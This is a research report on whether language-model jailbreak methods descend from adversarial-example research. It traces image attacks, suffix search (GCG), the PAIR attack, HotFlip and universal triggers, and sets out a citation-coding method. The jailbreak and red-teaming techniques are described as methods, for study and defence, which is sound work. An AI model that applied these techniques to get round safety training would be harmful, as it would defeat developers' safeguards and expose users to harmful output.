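# Citation links between language-model jailbreak research and the adversarial examples literature

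## What are adversarial examples, jailbreaks and red-teaming?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. The standard case is a photograph that an image classifier mislabels after a change too faint for the eye to notice. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In red-teaming, people or another model search a model for harmful behaviour so that it can be fixed.

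Researchers had studied adversarial examples in neural networks for about a decade by the time ChatGPT made jailbreaks a popular subject. Between 2022 and 2025 they published many papers on jailbreaks, automated red-teaming and adversarial suffixes, which are strings found by automated search that an attacker adds to a request to jailbreak a model. The methods in those papers may have come from earlier work on adversarial images, from red-teaming by the alignment community (roughly, the researchers who try to make AI systems act as people intend), or from somewhere else. Authors cite the work they drew on, or at least the work they admit to having drawn on, so we can use their reference lists to test where the methods came from.

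### Small changes to an image

Two groups arrived at adversarial examples for neural networks at nearly the same time and for different reasons. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what image networks had learned. They took an image *x* that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network give some other label *l*:

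minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* between 0 and 1

Here *f* is the classifier and ‖*r*‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change. The changes found were nearly invisible. On AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065. Random noise was much less effective at causing errors. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hard for a person to read, while deliberately chosen changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

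The other group came from computer security. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, wanted to know how easily an attacker could get a malicious PDF file past a detector. They gave the attacker a budget:

minimise *g*(*x*) subject to *d*(*x*, *x*⁰) ≤ *d*max

The function *g* is the detector's score for maliciousness, *x*⁰ is the original file, and *d*max is the most that the attacker may change. In the PDF experiment, *d*max limited the number of keywords the attacker could add, because removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it. Five to ten additions nearly always got a file past a linear classifier. Biggio and colleagues found the changes by gradient descent, which moves the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For inputs that can change only in whole steps, such as keyword counts,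 they suggested picking the neighbouring input whose change lines up best with that direction.

Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change that produces a given outcome. Biggio and colleagues address a similar problem, but they fix the size of the change and maximize its effect on the outcome. In *Wild Patterns*, a later history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal, since an attacker who can make a larger change will do so. Much image research adopted a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, such as allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8/255. Two attacks under the same limit can be compared by how many errors each causes.

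Szegedy and colleagues did not build on the security work. None of the thirteen references in their preprint is to research on attacking machine learning, although that research was by then almost ten years old. Biggio and Roli date it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter. Biggio and Roli complain that deep-learning researchers rediscovered much of what security researchers already knew. They have a stake in that claim, but the preprint's references support it. A close match between two methods therefore does not prove that one descends from the other.

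### Transfer and universality

An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a model other than the one it was made to fool. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by feeding examples made for one digit classifier to five others, and found error rates from 2% to 87%. They also trained networks on separate halves of the digit data. Examples made against a network from the first half fooled a similar network from the second half only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they scaled the distortion up by roughly 40%, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) fairly summarizes the finding as a variety of classifiers often misclassifying the same example, though the effect depended heavily on the pair of models and the size of the change.

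Transfer matters to an attacker who cannot see inside the target. Biggio and colleagues had already used it. Their attacker labelled just 100 files by querying the real detector, trained a surrogate detector on them, and attacked the surrogate. The same attacks were only slightly less successful against the real detector.

Universality is a separate property. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that works on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked for a single vector *v* that satisfies two conditions:

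‖*v*‖ ≤ *ξ*, and the probability that *x* + *v* gets a different label from *x* is at least 1 − *δ*

The first condition is the budget again, and the second sets the minimum share of natural images whose label the change must alter. With *ξ* at 10, on images whose brightest pixels average about 250, a single pattern computed from 10,000 photographs changed the label of between 78% and 94% of unseen photographs, depending on the network. The patterns also transferred between networks. One computed for VGG-19 fooled each of five other networks on more than half of the images, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called such patterns doubly universal. An adversarial suffix would be universal in this sense if it worked on many requests, and transferable if it worked on models its makers had never had access to.

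### Safety training and what a jailbreak does

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. They then tune it on examples of instructions and good answers, and usually after that on human judgements of which answers are better, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They do this tuning partly to make the model refuse certain requests.

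Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt *P* by submitting a modified prompt *P*′. A survey, *SoK* (2026), writes the modification as a transformation, *P*′ = *T*(*P*), and adds a judge that checks the response against the original request *P*, since the modified prompt may no longer look like what the attacker wants. Both definitions resemble the adversarial example *x* + *r*, because in each case someone alters an input that the model handles properly until the model no longer does.

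However, a jailbreak elicits an ability that the model already has, whereas an image attack causes an error. Wei and colleagues present this as a key distinction between jailbreaks and the older literature, and remark that jailbroken answers often seem informative and accurate. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes the consequences for research. In image work, the budget keeps the picture's meaning intact, because if an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, the answer "dog" is correct. A harmful answer is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so there is no natural limit on how far the prompt may change. Success is also harder to measure, because a wrong label is obvious but someone has to decide whether a text is harmful. Researchers now often leave that decision to another language model.

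This does not settle whether jailbreak research descends from work on adversarial examples. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) define an adversarial example more broadly, as an input designed to cause some incorrect behaviour. They count harmful text as one such behaviour and cite Szegedy and Biggio for the idea. By that definition, a jailbreak is an adversarial example. Even under the narrower definition, researchers could take a method for searching through inputs from one field and use it in the other by changing only its objective.

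### Red-teaming and the alignment community

The term "red team" comes from American military exercises of the 1960s, in which one side played the adversary. In *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trace its spread to computer security, airport security and eventually AI. They compare ordinary evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. Definitions of red-teaming vary widely. They quote one that describes a manual team effort to find a model's limits and another that describes intensive testing by subject experts. Neither obviously covers automated red-teaming, in which one language model writes test prompts for another, a method Ethan Perez and colleagues used in 2022.

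Red-teaming is an activity and a jailbreak is an input, so a single prompt can be a jailbreak and also come from red-teaming. Verma and colleagues list jailbreaks as one branch of a taxonomy of red-teaming attacks. Wei and colleagues mention red-teaming as a precaution developers take, and adapt their main set of 32 test prompts from the red-teaming efforts of OpenAI and Anthropic. The use of "jailbreak" or "red-teaming" in a paper's title is therefore weak evidence about where its methods came from.

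The alignment community is more loosely defined. Sam Bowman, in a guide for newcomers posted on the Alignment Forum in 2022, described its project as making sure that AI progress does not end in catastrophe for civilisation. He named a core of about a dozen people, along with organisations such as Redwood Research, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and warned that the list was subjective. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes several overlapping communities, with roots in effective altruism and the study of existential risk, that have merged around shared web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a complaint from researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) that newcomers to interpretability (the study of models' inner workings) "reinvent"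 or "rediscover" existing methods. If red-teaming researchers had the same habit, they would cite little outside work even where their ideas were old.

Some recent definitions of AI safety and alignment are too broad for this report. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counts Google Research and Meta as AI safety organisations, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats robustness, like red-teaming, as a branch of alignment research. If robustness is part of alignment by definition, we can't ask which of the two fields a method came from. A workable category, alignment-community red-teaming, includes only papers devoted to red-teaming by laboratory safety teams and alignment organisations. Papers on RLHF and similar techniques need a separate category, alignment training work, because attack papers usually cite them as the methods being attacked.

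### Text research and the public

Jailbreak papers could easily cite text adversarial work more than they cite image or alignment research. The spam studies of 2004 attacked text nine years before the famous image results, and researchers in natural language processing later built their own literature. Carlini and colleagues list attacks from 2017 onwards on question answering, document classification and sentiment analysis, and more recent ones that make a language model produce toxic completions. Some of these attacks swap words by rule of thumb. Others optimise over discrete text, which is much closer to searching for an adversarial suffix than changing pixels is. The category of text adversarial work covers these attacks and automated prompt search. The 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues is hard to categorise because later authors cite it beside Szegedy's, which puts it with the image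 work, but its main experiment used no images.

The fourth candidate is the public. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media from its first release, and Wei and colleagues say that many attacks were "discovered and shared in a decentralized manner". *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how researchers refined early jailbreaks by hand or scraped them from Reddit and Discord. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) finds no single well-documented event that began the practice. The category of public jailbreak sources covers forum posts, social media, personal sites and news reports that describe jailbreaks.

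### What each origin would leave in the reference lists

There are therefore five hypotheses, one for each of the four sources and one for a mixture. Almost all of them are consistent with an attack paper citing nearly everything, since authors routinely mention neighbouring fields in an introduction. The hypotheses differ in which method citations they predict. Method citations credit a procedure, objective or algorithm that the citing paper uses or modifies, while framing citations give only background, motivation or contrast.

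| Main origin of the methods | What method citations should point to | What else the reference lists should show |
|---|---|---|
| Image robustness | Image attacks and defences, for the objective, the search procedure or the test of transfer | Red-teaming papers appear mainly as motivation |
| Alignment red-teaming | Papers from laboratory safety teams and alignment organisations | Image papers appear in a passing sentence or not at all |
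| Text research | Attacks on text classifiers and language models, and automated prompt search | Image papers turn up one step back, in the text papers' own lists |
| Public users | Forum posts, social media, personal sites and news reports | Few academic sources for the jailbreaks themselves |
| A mixture | Different sources for different kinds of paper | Suffix, red-teaming and hand-written jailbreak papers each show their own pattern |

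The image and text hypotheses are the hardest to separate. If text researchers took their methods from image researchers, an adversarial suffix paper that cites only text attacks still draws indirectly on the image work. Counting only direct citations would miss that link, so an analysis must also trace the paper's main technique back through its sources.

The public hypothesis has the opposite weakness, because citations are likely to understate the public's contribution. Academics routinely cite each other but are much less used to citing anonymous posts, and a prompt that many people have shared may have no identifiable author. A low count of public sources is therefore weak evidence that the public contributed little, while a high count would be strong evidence that it contributed a lot.

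The mixture hypothesis is the safest guess because every paper cites a mixture of sources. It is informative only if the sources vary with the type of attack, for example if papers on suffix attacks cite optimisation research while studies of hand-written jailbreaks cite Reddit.

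## How can reference lists show where a research method came from?

The hypotheses predict different method citations, so testing them requires deciding whether each reference credits a method. Readers who apply the rules below to the same papers should get nearly the same numbers, and can see where they disagree.

No one appears to have published a count of how often jailbreak papers cite the adversarial examples literature. The nearest studies measure what AI safety papers are about. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications by topic up to 2019. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, sorted 383 papers by risk and method, and found that terms for adversarial attack and defence form a separate cluster in titles and abstracts. But shared vocabulary doesn't show which researchers learned from which.

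### The twenty papers

The sample has four groups of five papers.

- On adversarial suffixes and related prompt search: Jones and colleagues, *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023); Carlini and colleagues, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023); Zou and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023); Liu, Xu and colleagues, *AutoDAN* (2023); Andriushchenko and colleagues, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024).
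- On red-teaming: Perez and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022); Ganguli and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022); Casper and colleagues, *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023); Chao, Robey and colleagues, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023); Mehrotra and colleagues, *Tree of Attacks* (2023).
- On jailbreaks that people wrote or designed: Wei and colleagues, *Jailbroken* (2023); Shen and colleagues, *"Do Anything Now"* (2023); Liu, Deng and colleagues, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023); Zeng and colleagues, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024); Anil and colleagues, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024).
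- On defences and benchmarks: Jain and colleagues, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023); Robey and colleagues, *SmoothLLM* (2023); Mazeika and colleagues, *HarmBench* (2024); Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, *JailbreakBench* (2024); Sharma and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

These twenty papers were hand-picked for prominence and a spread of years, but the spread is uneven, with twelve papers from 2023 and only one from 2025. The shares therefore describe these papers and not the whole literature, since little-known papers may well cite differently.

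Some papers could fit in two groups. The paper by Chao, Robey and colleagues has "jailbreaking" in its title, but it is grouped with the red-teaming papers because its method, PAIR, uses one language model to attack another.

A paper's reference list can also change between the first preprint and the conference version, for instance when a reviewer asks for a missing citation. Each tally therefore has to be labeled with the version it uses.

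### The coding rules

1. Take the reference list of the named version and count every entry once. Call the total *N*.
2. Put each cited work into one of the five categories (image-domain robustness work, text adversarial work, alignment-community red-teaming, alignment training work, public jailbreak sources) or into "other". Judge by the cited work itself and not by the sentence that cites it. Works under "other", such as model documentation, stay in *N*.
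3. Find every mention of the cited work, including those in captions and appendices, and record the strongest role it has anywhere. A method citation ranks highest. Next comes a material citation, which credits a dataset, model or baseline that the authors used in their experiments. A framing citation ranks lowest.
4. List every case in which a second reader could reasonably choose another code.

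The third rule exists because authors often introduce a work as background and then use it ten pages later. Someone who codes only the introduction will miss the later use.

For a category *c*, let *n* be the number of references in that category and *m* the number of those that are method citations. Let *M* be the paper's method citations in all categories together. There are three measures:

- presence: whether *n* is at least 1
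- share of references: *n* / *N*
- share of method citations: *m* / *M*

Suppose a paper has 60 references, including 12 to image work and 3 to text work. It has four method citations, one to an image paper and three to text papers. Image work then makes up 20% of the references and text work 5%, but text work has 75% of the method citations. The presence measure gives the same result for both categories because both are present. In the last measure, recoding a single citation when *M* is 4 changes a share by 25 percentage points, so the raw counts have to appear beside the percentages.

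Coders need to decide in advance how to classify two kinds of cited work. The 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues counts as image-domain robustness work and also goes on the list of doubtful cases. Attacks on language models, including the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues, count as text adversarial work. That category is right for them, but it means that a 2024 paper that builds on Zou's search can receive a text code even if Zou took the search from image research.

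### One paragraph, coded in full

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activity. The paper appeared in January 2026, too late for the sample, but its 61 references include seven of the twenty sampled papers.

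The paper's section on jailbreaking opens with adversarial examples, which it calls a "foundational and unsolved problem", citing Szegedy and colleagues. It then presents jailbreaking as the form this problem takes in language models. Within a few sentences, it also cites Zou and colleagues for GCG, their automated suffix search, and Perez and colleagues for using language models to write red-teaming test cases. In the same passage, it cites Chao, Robey and colleagues for PAIR, in which an attacking model refines its prompt over repeated attempts.

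Someone who read only this passage would code all four citations as framing, because the passage recounts history without using any of the cited work. Reading the rest of the paper would change two of those codes.

| Cited work | Category | Place in the jailbreaking section | Use elsewhere in the paper | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Image-domain robustness work | Source for the problem of adversarial examples | None | Framing |
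| Zou and colleagues | Text adversarial work | Pioneers of automated prompt search | Example of the jailbreaks in a test set | Material |
| Perez and colleagues | Alignment-community red-teaming | Language models as writers of test cases | None | Framing |
| Chao, Robey and colleagues | Text adversarial work | Repeated attack by one model on another | Model for an early version of a red-teaming test set | Method |

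Kramár and colleagues cite Zou's GCG paper for test data, so the citation is coded as material. To test their probes against known jailbreaks, they applied a list of string-altering functions to harmful prompts, which produced 17,108 test prompts. Their example of such a function is appending a suffix as in the GCG paper. If they ran the GCG search themselves, the citation could arguably be coded as a method citation, so it belongs on the list of doubtful cases. They name no other source for the functions, so they don't credit whoever devised the other jailbreaks, whether academics or forum users.

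The code for Chao is more awkward. For another test set, Kramár and colleagues first built an attack modelled on PAIR, with up to ten turns in which the attacker learned whether its previous attempts had worked. They ran it on 100 harmful requests with 20 random starts each. They then asked whether the feedback helped at all. If *M*₁ of the 20 starts succeed on the first turn, then *T* independent first turns should succeed at least once with probability

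1 − (1 − *M*₁/20)^*T*

Summed over the 100 requests, this was higher than the success rate of the attack with feedback for every *T* above 1. They dropped the repeated turns, and the test set behind their main results comes from a single attempt per request. A method citation can point to something researchers tried and abandoned. Under the rules, the citation of PAIR is a method citation because they modified its procedure and reported experiments with it.

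The code "framing" looks least fair for the citation to Perez. In the final test set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites each harmful request as a narrative, so a language model is writing red-teaming prompts, an idea that Kramár and colleagues credit to Perez two sections later. But they don't cite Perez where they describe the test set, perhaps because by 2026 the idea no longer seemed to need a source. The code still has to be framing, because otherwise the coder would be guessing from resemblance that the paper drew on Perez, and the reason for using citations is to avoid such guesses.

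The paper's full reference list includes image work, text work, red-teaming from the alignment community and alignment training work, a mix that fits almost any of the hypotheses. Three of the 61 references, or about 5%, are to image-domain robustness work: Szegedy's paper and two on robustness theory, which come up in a discussion of chaining classifiers together. None of the three supplies a procedure, so the image share of method citations is zero. The procedures that Kramár and colleagues credit come mostly from earlier work on probes and from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by having a language model rewrite them. The Szegedy citation is good evidence that they think of jailbreaks as adversarial examples, but no evidence that they got a method from image research, although one might have reached them indirectly through GCG and PAIR.

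### Citations that reflect little influence

Studies since 1975 have found that many citations are not essential to the papers that contain them. Moravcsik and Murugesan (1975) classified 706 references in 30 articles on theoretical high-energy physics and judged 41% perfunctory and 14% negative, according to Nicolaisen's critical review of the field, *Citation Analysis*. Chubin and Moitra (1975) classified the references in 43 physics articles and judged only 20% nonessential. Cano (1989) asked engineers about their own references in 42 articles, and they called 26% nonessential.

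In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) found that more than half of citations reflect little or no intellectual influence on the people citing. They surveyed nearly 10,000 authors about specific papers each had cited, instead of inferring influence from the text, as one of the team explains in LSE's *citation counts reinforce the influence of highly cited papers* (2022).

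If about half of a jailbreak paper's references are ornamental, the share-of-references measure mostly reflects which fields it is customary to mention. Such customs also spread when researchers copy citations from earlier papers. Nicolaisen describes a study by Broadus of a 1975 textbook that got one word wrong in the title of a 1964 article. Of 148 later papers citing both works, 23% repeated the mistake. Jailbreak researchers could similarly copy citations to the same three or four famous image papers from the introductions of earlier papers.

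Teplitskiy and colleagues found that citations of already highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect substantial influence. But Moed and Garfield found in 2003 that authors with shorter reference lists cite proportionally fewer authoritative works, which suggests that famous papers are among the first that authors leave out when they have to choose. Szegedy's paper could therefore be a real influence in one reference list and decoration in another, and only the text around the citation can show which.

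Counting method citations separately removes most of this noise, since a paper is unlikely to credit a procedure by accident. Method citations are also easier to code. Calling a citation "perfunctory" depends on the coder's view of what a paper needs, which may be why the estimates range from 20% to 41%. Coders can usually tell from the text whether a paper used a procedure from the cited work. Coding by purpose can be reasonably consistent. In *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, a follow-up to the 1975 study, Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978) reported that tests of reproducibility strengthened their scheme. They also found that Soviet articles had far fewer references than others, so shares are better than raw totals for comparing groups with different citation habits.

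None of this reveals motives, and Chubin and Moitra themselves doubted that reading a paper could show why its authors cited what they did. Brooks asked 26 researchers about roughly 900 references in their own articles and found that about 70% of the references had more than one motive. Recording only the strongest role loses the other motives. That is acceptable here because the test concerns who supplied a procedure, and an author can credit a procedure while also wanting to impress a reviewer.

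### Influences that leave no citation

Missing citations are a worse problem than superfluous ones, which a coder can at least discount. The biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts (1986) read 15 papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew, and identified the earlier works that had evidently influenced each. They estimated that the papers needed at least 719 references to cover these influences, but found only 216, or 30%. Coverage in individual papers ranged from 0% to 64%. The estimate depends on the MacRobertses' own view of what counts as an influence, and they were campaigning against the use of citation analysis to evaluate research. Even if they overestimated the gap by a factor of two, authors would still be omitting many of their influences.

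The sociologist Robert Merton was more optimistic. He held that training and peer review get authors, on the whole, to acknowledge their sources. But he also described an exception, obliteration by incorporation, in which an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without naming or knowing its source. In the Gemini paper, for example, Kramár and colleagues trained their probes with AdamW, a standard optimisation algorithm, and built them with ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, without citing a source for either.

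Researchers may stop citing the source of a method once it is widely known. In jailbreak research, this matters most for testing the hypothesis that the field's methods came from adversarial image research. Transfer attacks, attack budgets and the distinction between attackers who can and can't see inside a model were all established before ChatGPT existed. An author in 2024 could use any of them without a citation, much as one uses AdamW. A low count of citations to image methods is therefore weaker evidence against descent from image research than a high count would be for it. Sources take years to drop out of reference lists, so the first papers to apply a technique to language models should cite its sources more fully than later papers do, and they deserve more weight.

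Defenders of citation analysis grant that single reference lists are unreliable. Small argued in 1987 that the issue is whether references work "statistically, in the aggregate, as an indicator of influence". Nederhof and Van Raan argued much the same that year, provided the sample is large enough. Twenty papers are too few for that argument to apply. A gap of a few percentage points between two groups of five means nothing, and a conclusion about where methods came from needs support from what individual authors wrote about their procedures.

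### Why the coding is by hand

A much larger sample would help, and software can classify citations in bulk. The best-known attempt, *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), covers natural language processing, one of the candidate source fields. It sorts citations into six functions: background, motivation, use, extension, comparison or contrast, and future work. Two trained annotators coded each of 1,969 citations, and the team then settled the disagreements. Background accounted for 1,021 citations, use for 365 and extension for 73. Use and extension, the categories that cover method citations, make up only 22% of the total, even though the team had sought out extra examples of extension. If jailbreak papers are similar, many will have only a handful of method citations each.

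Jurgens and colleagues then trained a classifier and applied it to more than 20,000 papers. The classifier scored 0.530 out of 1, with the six functions weighted equally. The best earlier system scored 0.410, and labelling everything as background scored 0.092. This was a clear improvement, and accurate enough to follow trends across a field, where many of the errors cancel out. But in a single paper with five method citations, errors at that rate could reverse the result.

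The standard citation categories also don't quite suit a test of lineage, which has to separate methods from data. Jurgens and colleagues put both under "use", and *SemanticCite* (2025), a newer automatic system built on their scheme, also groups datasets with algorithms. Jurgens and colleagues found that as natural language processing matured, its authors increasingly used and compared themselves with the same few works. Similarly, everyone who runs a well-known attack as a baseline will cite it, including people whose own method doesn't draw on it at all. *SemanticCite* does have a separate class for extension, which is closer to a method citation and which its makers treat as a sign of "direct intellectual lineage". An earlier version of the Jurgens study, *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), also distinguished citations essential for understanding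 a contribution from those that position a paper within its field, which is roughly the distinction between method and framing citations.

### Following a method backwards

Hummon and Doreian (1989) proposed a way to trace the main line of descent through a citation network, now called main path analysis, and tried it on about 40 milestones in the history of DNA research. They treated each citation as a link and counted how many routes from the oldest works to the newest pass through it. The main path follows the links with the most routes. For example, if three early papers lead into paper A, A leads only to B, and B leads to five later papers, then 3 × 5 = 15 routes pass through the link from A to B.

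The basic technique gives a passing mention the same weight as a borrowed algorithm. Many authors cite Szegedy's paper in an opening sentence, so it would probably appear near the start of the main path even if nobody had used its method. This report therefore traces only method citations. The trace starts with the central procedure of a suffix paper, moves to the work credited for that procedure, and repeats this step until it reaches a paper that credits no earlier work. Where a paper credits two sources, the trace follows both.

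A resemblance between two procedures isn't enough to add a link, or the trace would wrongly join Szegedy's work to Biggio's.

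## How did gradient attacks on images lead to gradient search over words?

A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the loss. Image researchers were using gradients to alter pixels by 2014, and language-model researchers were using them to choose words by early 2023.

### One step or many on an image

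Szegedy and colleagues had found each adversarial image with a slow optimisation routine. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the routine with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε·sign(∇*L*)

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so each pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

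Goodfellow and his co-authors justified their attack by starting from a linear classifier, which scores an image as *w*·*x*. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most damaging change is ε·sign(*w*), and it moves the score by ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* the average size of a weight. With 10,000 pixels, an *m* of 0.1 and an ε of only 0.01, changes too small to see add up to move the score by 10. They guessed that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same step to work on them. With ε at 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, it produced an error rate of 99.9% on a simple digit classifier and 89.4% on a stronger network. They also wanted to defend against such attacks. Because the attack took little computation, they could generate adversarial examples throughout training, and this adversarial training reduced the stronger network's error rate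 on such examples to 17.9%.

A single step is only as good as the linear guess behind it. Kurakin and colleagues took several smaller steps and clipped the total change at ε, a refinement that worked better, according to Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the repeated version as projected gradient descent:

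*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + α·sign(∇*L*))

The step size is α, and Π moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues started the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They present the fast gradient sign method as the one-step case of their attack, so within image research their attack clearly builds on that method. But they describe projected gradient descent as the standard method for large constrained optimisation problems, so the general technique did not originate in image research.

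### Why neither method works directly on words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to an embedding, but following it usually leads to a point that corresponds to no token.

A sentiment classifier might have a vocabulary of three words, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If a film review contains the first word and the gradient of the loss at its embedding is (0.5, 2), the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1 changes the embedding to (1.1, 0.1). No word in the vocabulary has that embedding, whereas a pixel made slightly brighter is still a valid pixel.

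The attacker could round to the nearest word, but here that is (1, 0), the word already in the review, so rounding after every small step never changes the word. A larger step can change it, since moving along the gradient by α gives (1 + 0.5α, 2α), and the nearest word becomes (0, 1) once α exceeds 2/3. But the right step size depends on how far apart the words are.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a classifier of film reviews. Unlike earlier attackers of image classifiers, they had to choose from a finite set of about 10,000 legitimate embeddings. They computed the signs of the gradient and picked the dictionary word whose difference from the current word best matched those signs. Changing about 9 words in reviews averaging 71 words made the classifier wrong on all 2,000 training reviews. This was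 a fairly easy test, since the classifier was only 78% accurate on unseen reviews and the swaps could ignore grammar, as when the attack put "Excellent" at the start of a complaint.

Papernot and colleagues say they are adapting algorithms from work on images, including the fast gradient sign method and an earlier attack of their own, so gradient search over words has at least one direct, credited link to image attacks.

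### HotFlip's estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoided rounding altogether. They started from the list of permitted replacements and used the gradient to score each one. For a small move away from the current embedding, the first-order Taylor approximation is

*L*(*e*_new) ≈ *L*(*e*_old) + (*e*_new − *e*_old)·∇*L*

so replacing one word by another changes the loss by about (*e*_new − *e*_old)·∇*L*. In the three-word example, the two possible replacements for (1, 0) score as follows:

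- For (0, 1), the difference is (−1, 1), and the estimate is −0.5 + 2 = +1.5.
- For (−1, 0), the difference is (−2, 0), and the estimate is −1.0.

The attacker picks (0, 1) because the other word would probably make the classifier more confident in the right answer. The attacker has no step size to tune, and every candidate is a real word.

Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly attacked classifiers that read individual characters, and wrote the estimate slightly differently. They represented each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the alphabet. Changing *a* to *b* removes the 1 at *a* and adds a 1 at *b*, so the estimated effect is the derivative at *b* minus the derivative at *a*. If a model looks up embeddings from such lists, the chain rule turns this difference into the formula above.

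The estimate scores every possible change with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Computing the effects exactly takes a separate forward pass for each change, or nearly 14,000 passes for a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet. But the approximation holds only for small moves, and two words can be far apart. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recomputed the gradient after each change and used beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of changes under consideration. This fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label.

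Changing words was harder because Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Under those rules, they could create only 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the correctly classified test sentences. HotFlip became far more powerful once later researchers stopped trying to preserve the text's meaning.

### One string for every input

In 2019 Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, who had worked on universal perturbations for images, helped bring the idea to text. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, by Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, describes a search for one sequence of words that would mislead a classifier when inserted into any input. Instead of a single image pattern *v*, they looked for a word sequence *w* that maximised the average loss over many texts. They explained that methods for attacking image classifiers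 cannot be applied directly because text is discrete, so they used the rounding approach, which takes a gradient step and then chooses the word whose embedding points in the most similar direction. A step size of 1 worked well, which is much larger than is usual in image attacks but makes sense if a step has to reach another word.

Adding one word to the front of each article reduced the accuracy of a four-topic news classifier from 93% to 50%. Adding three words reduced it to 25%, which is chance for four topics. Five random words lowered accuracy by only about 5%. The effect of a single word varied a lot between models, however, and a network that read the text in both directions was still 89% accurate with one word added.

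Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, had the same aim and cited Behjati's study as parallel work. They called their triggers "a new form of universal adversarial perturbation" and credited Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the original form. Their search built on HotFlip. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, used HotFlip's estimate to shortlist replacements for each position in the trigger, and then ran the model to find the actual loss for each shortlisted candidate.

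Wallace and colleagues also tried the rounding approach, which is closer to image attacks, roughly following Papernot and colleagues. It converged more slowly, and they preferred the method from text research. Three trigger words reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86% to 29%, and triggers found on one model often worked on others.

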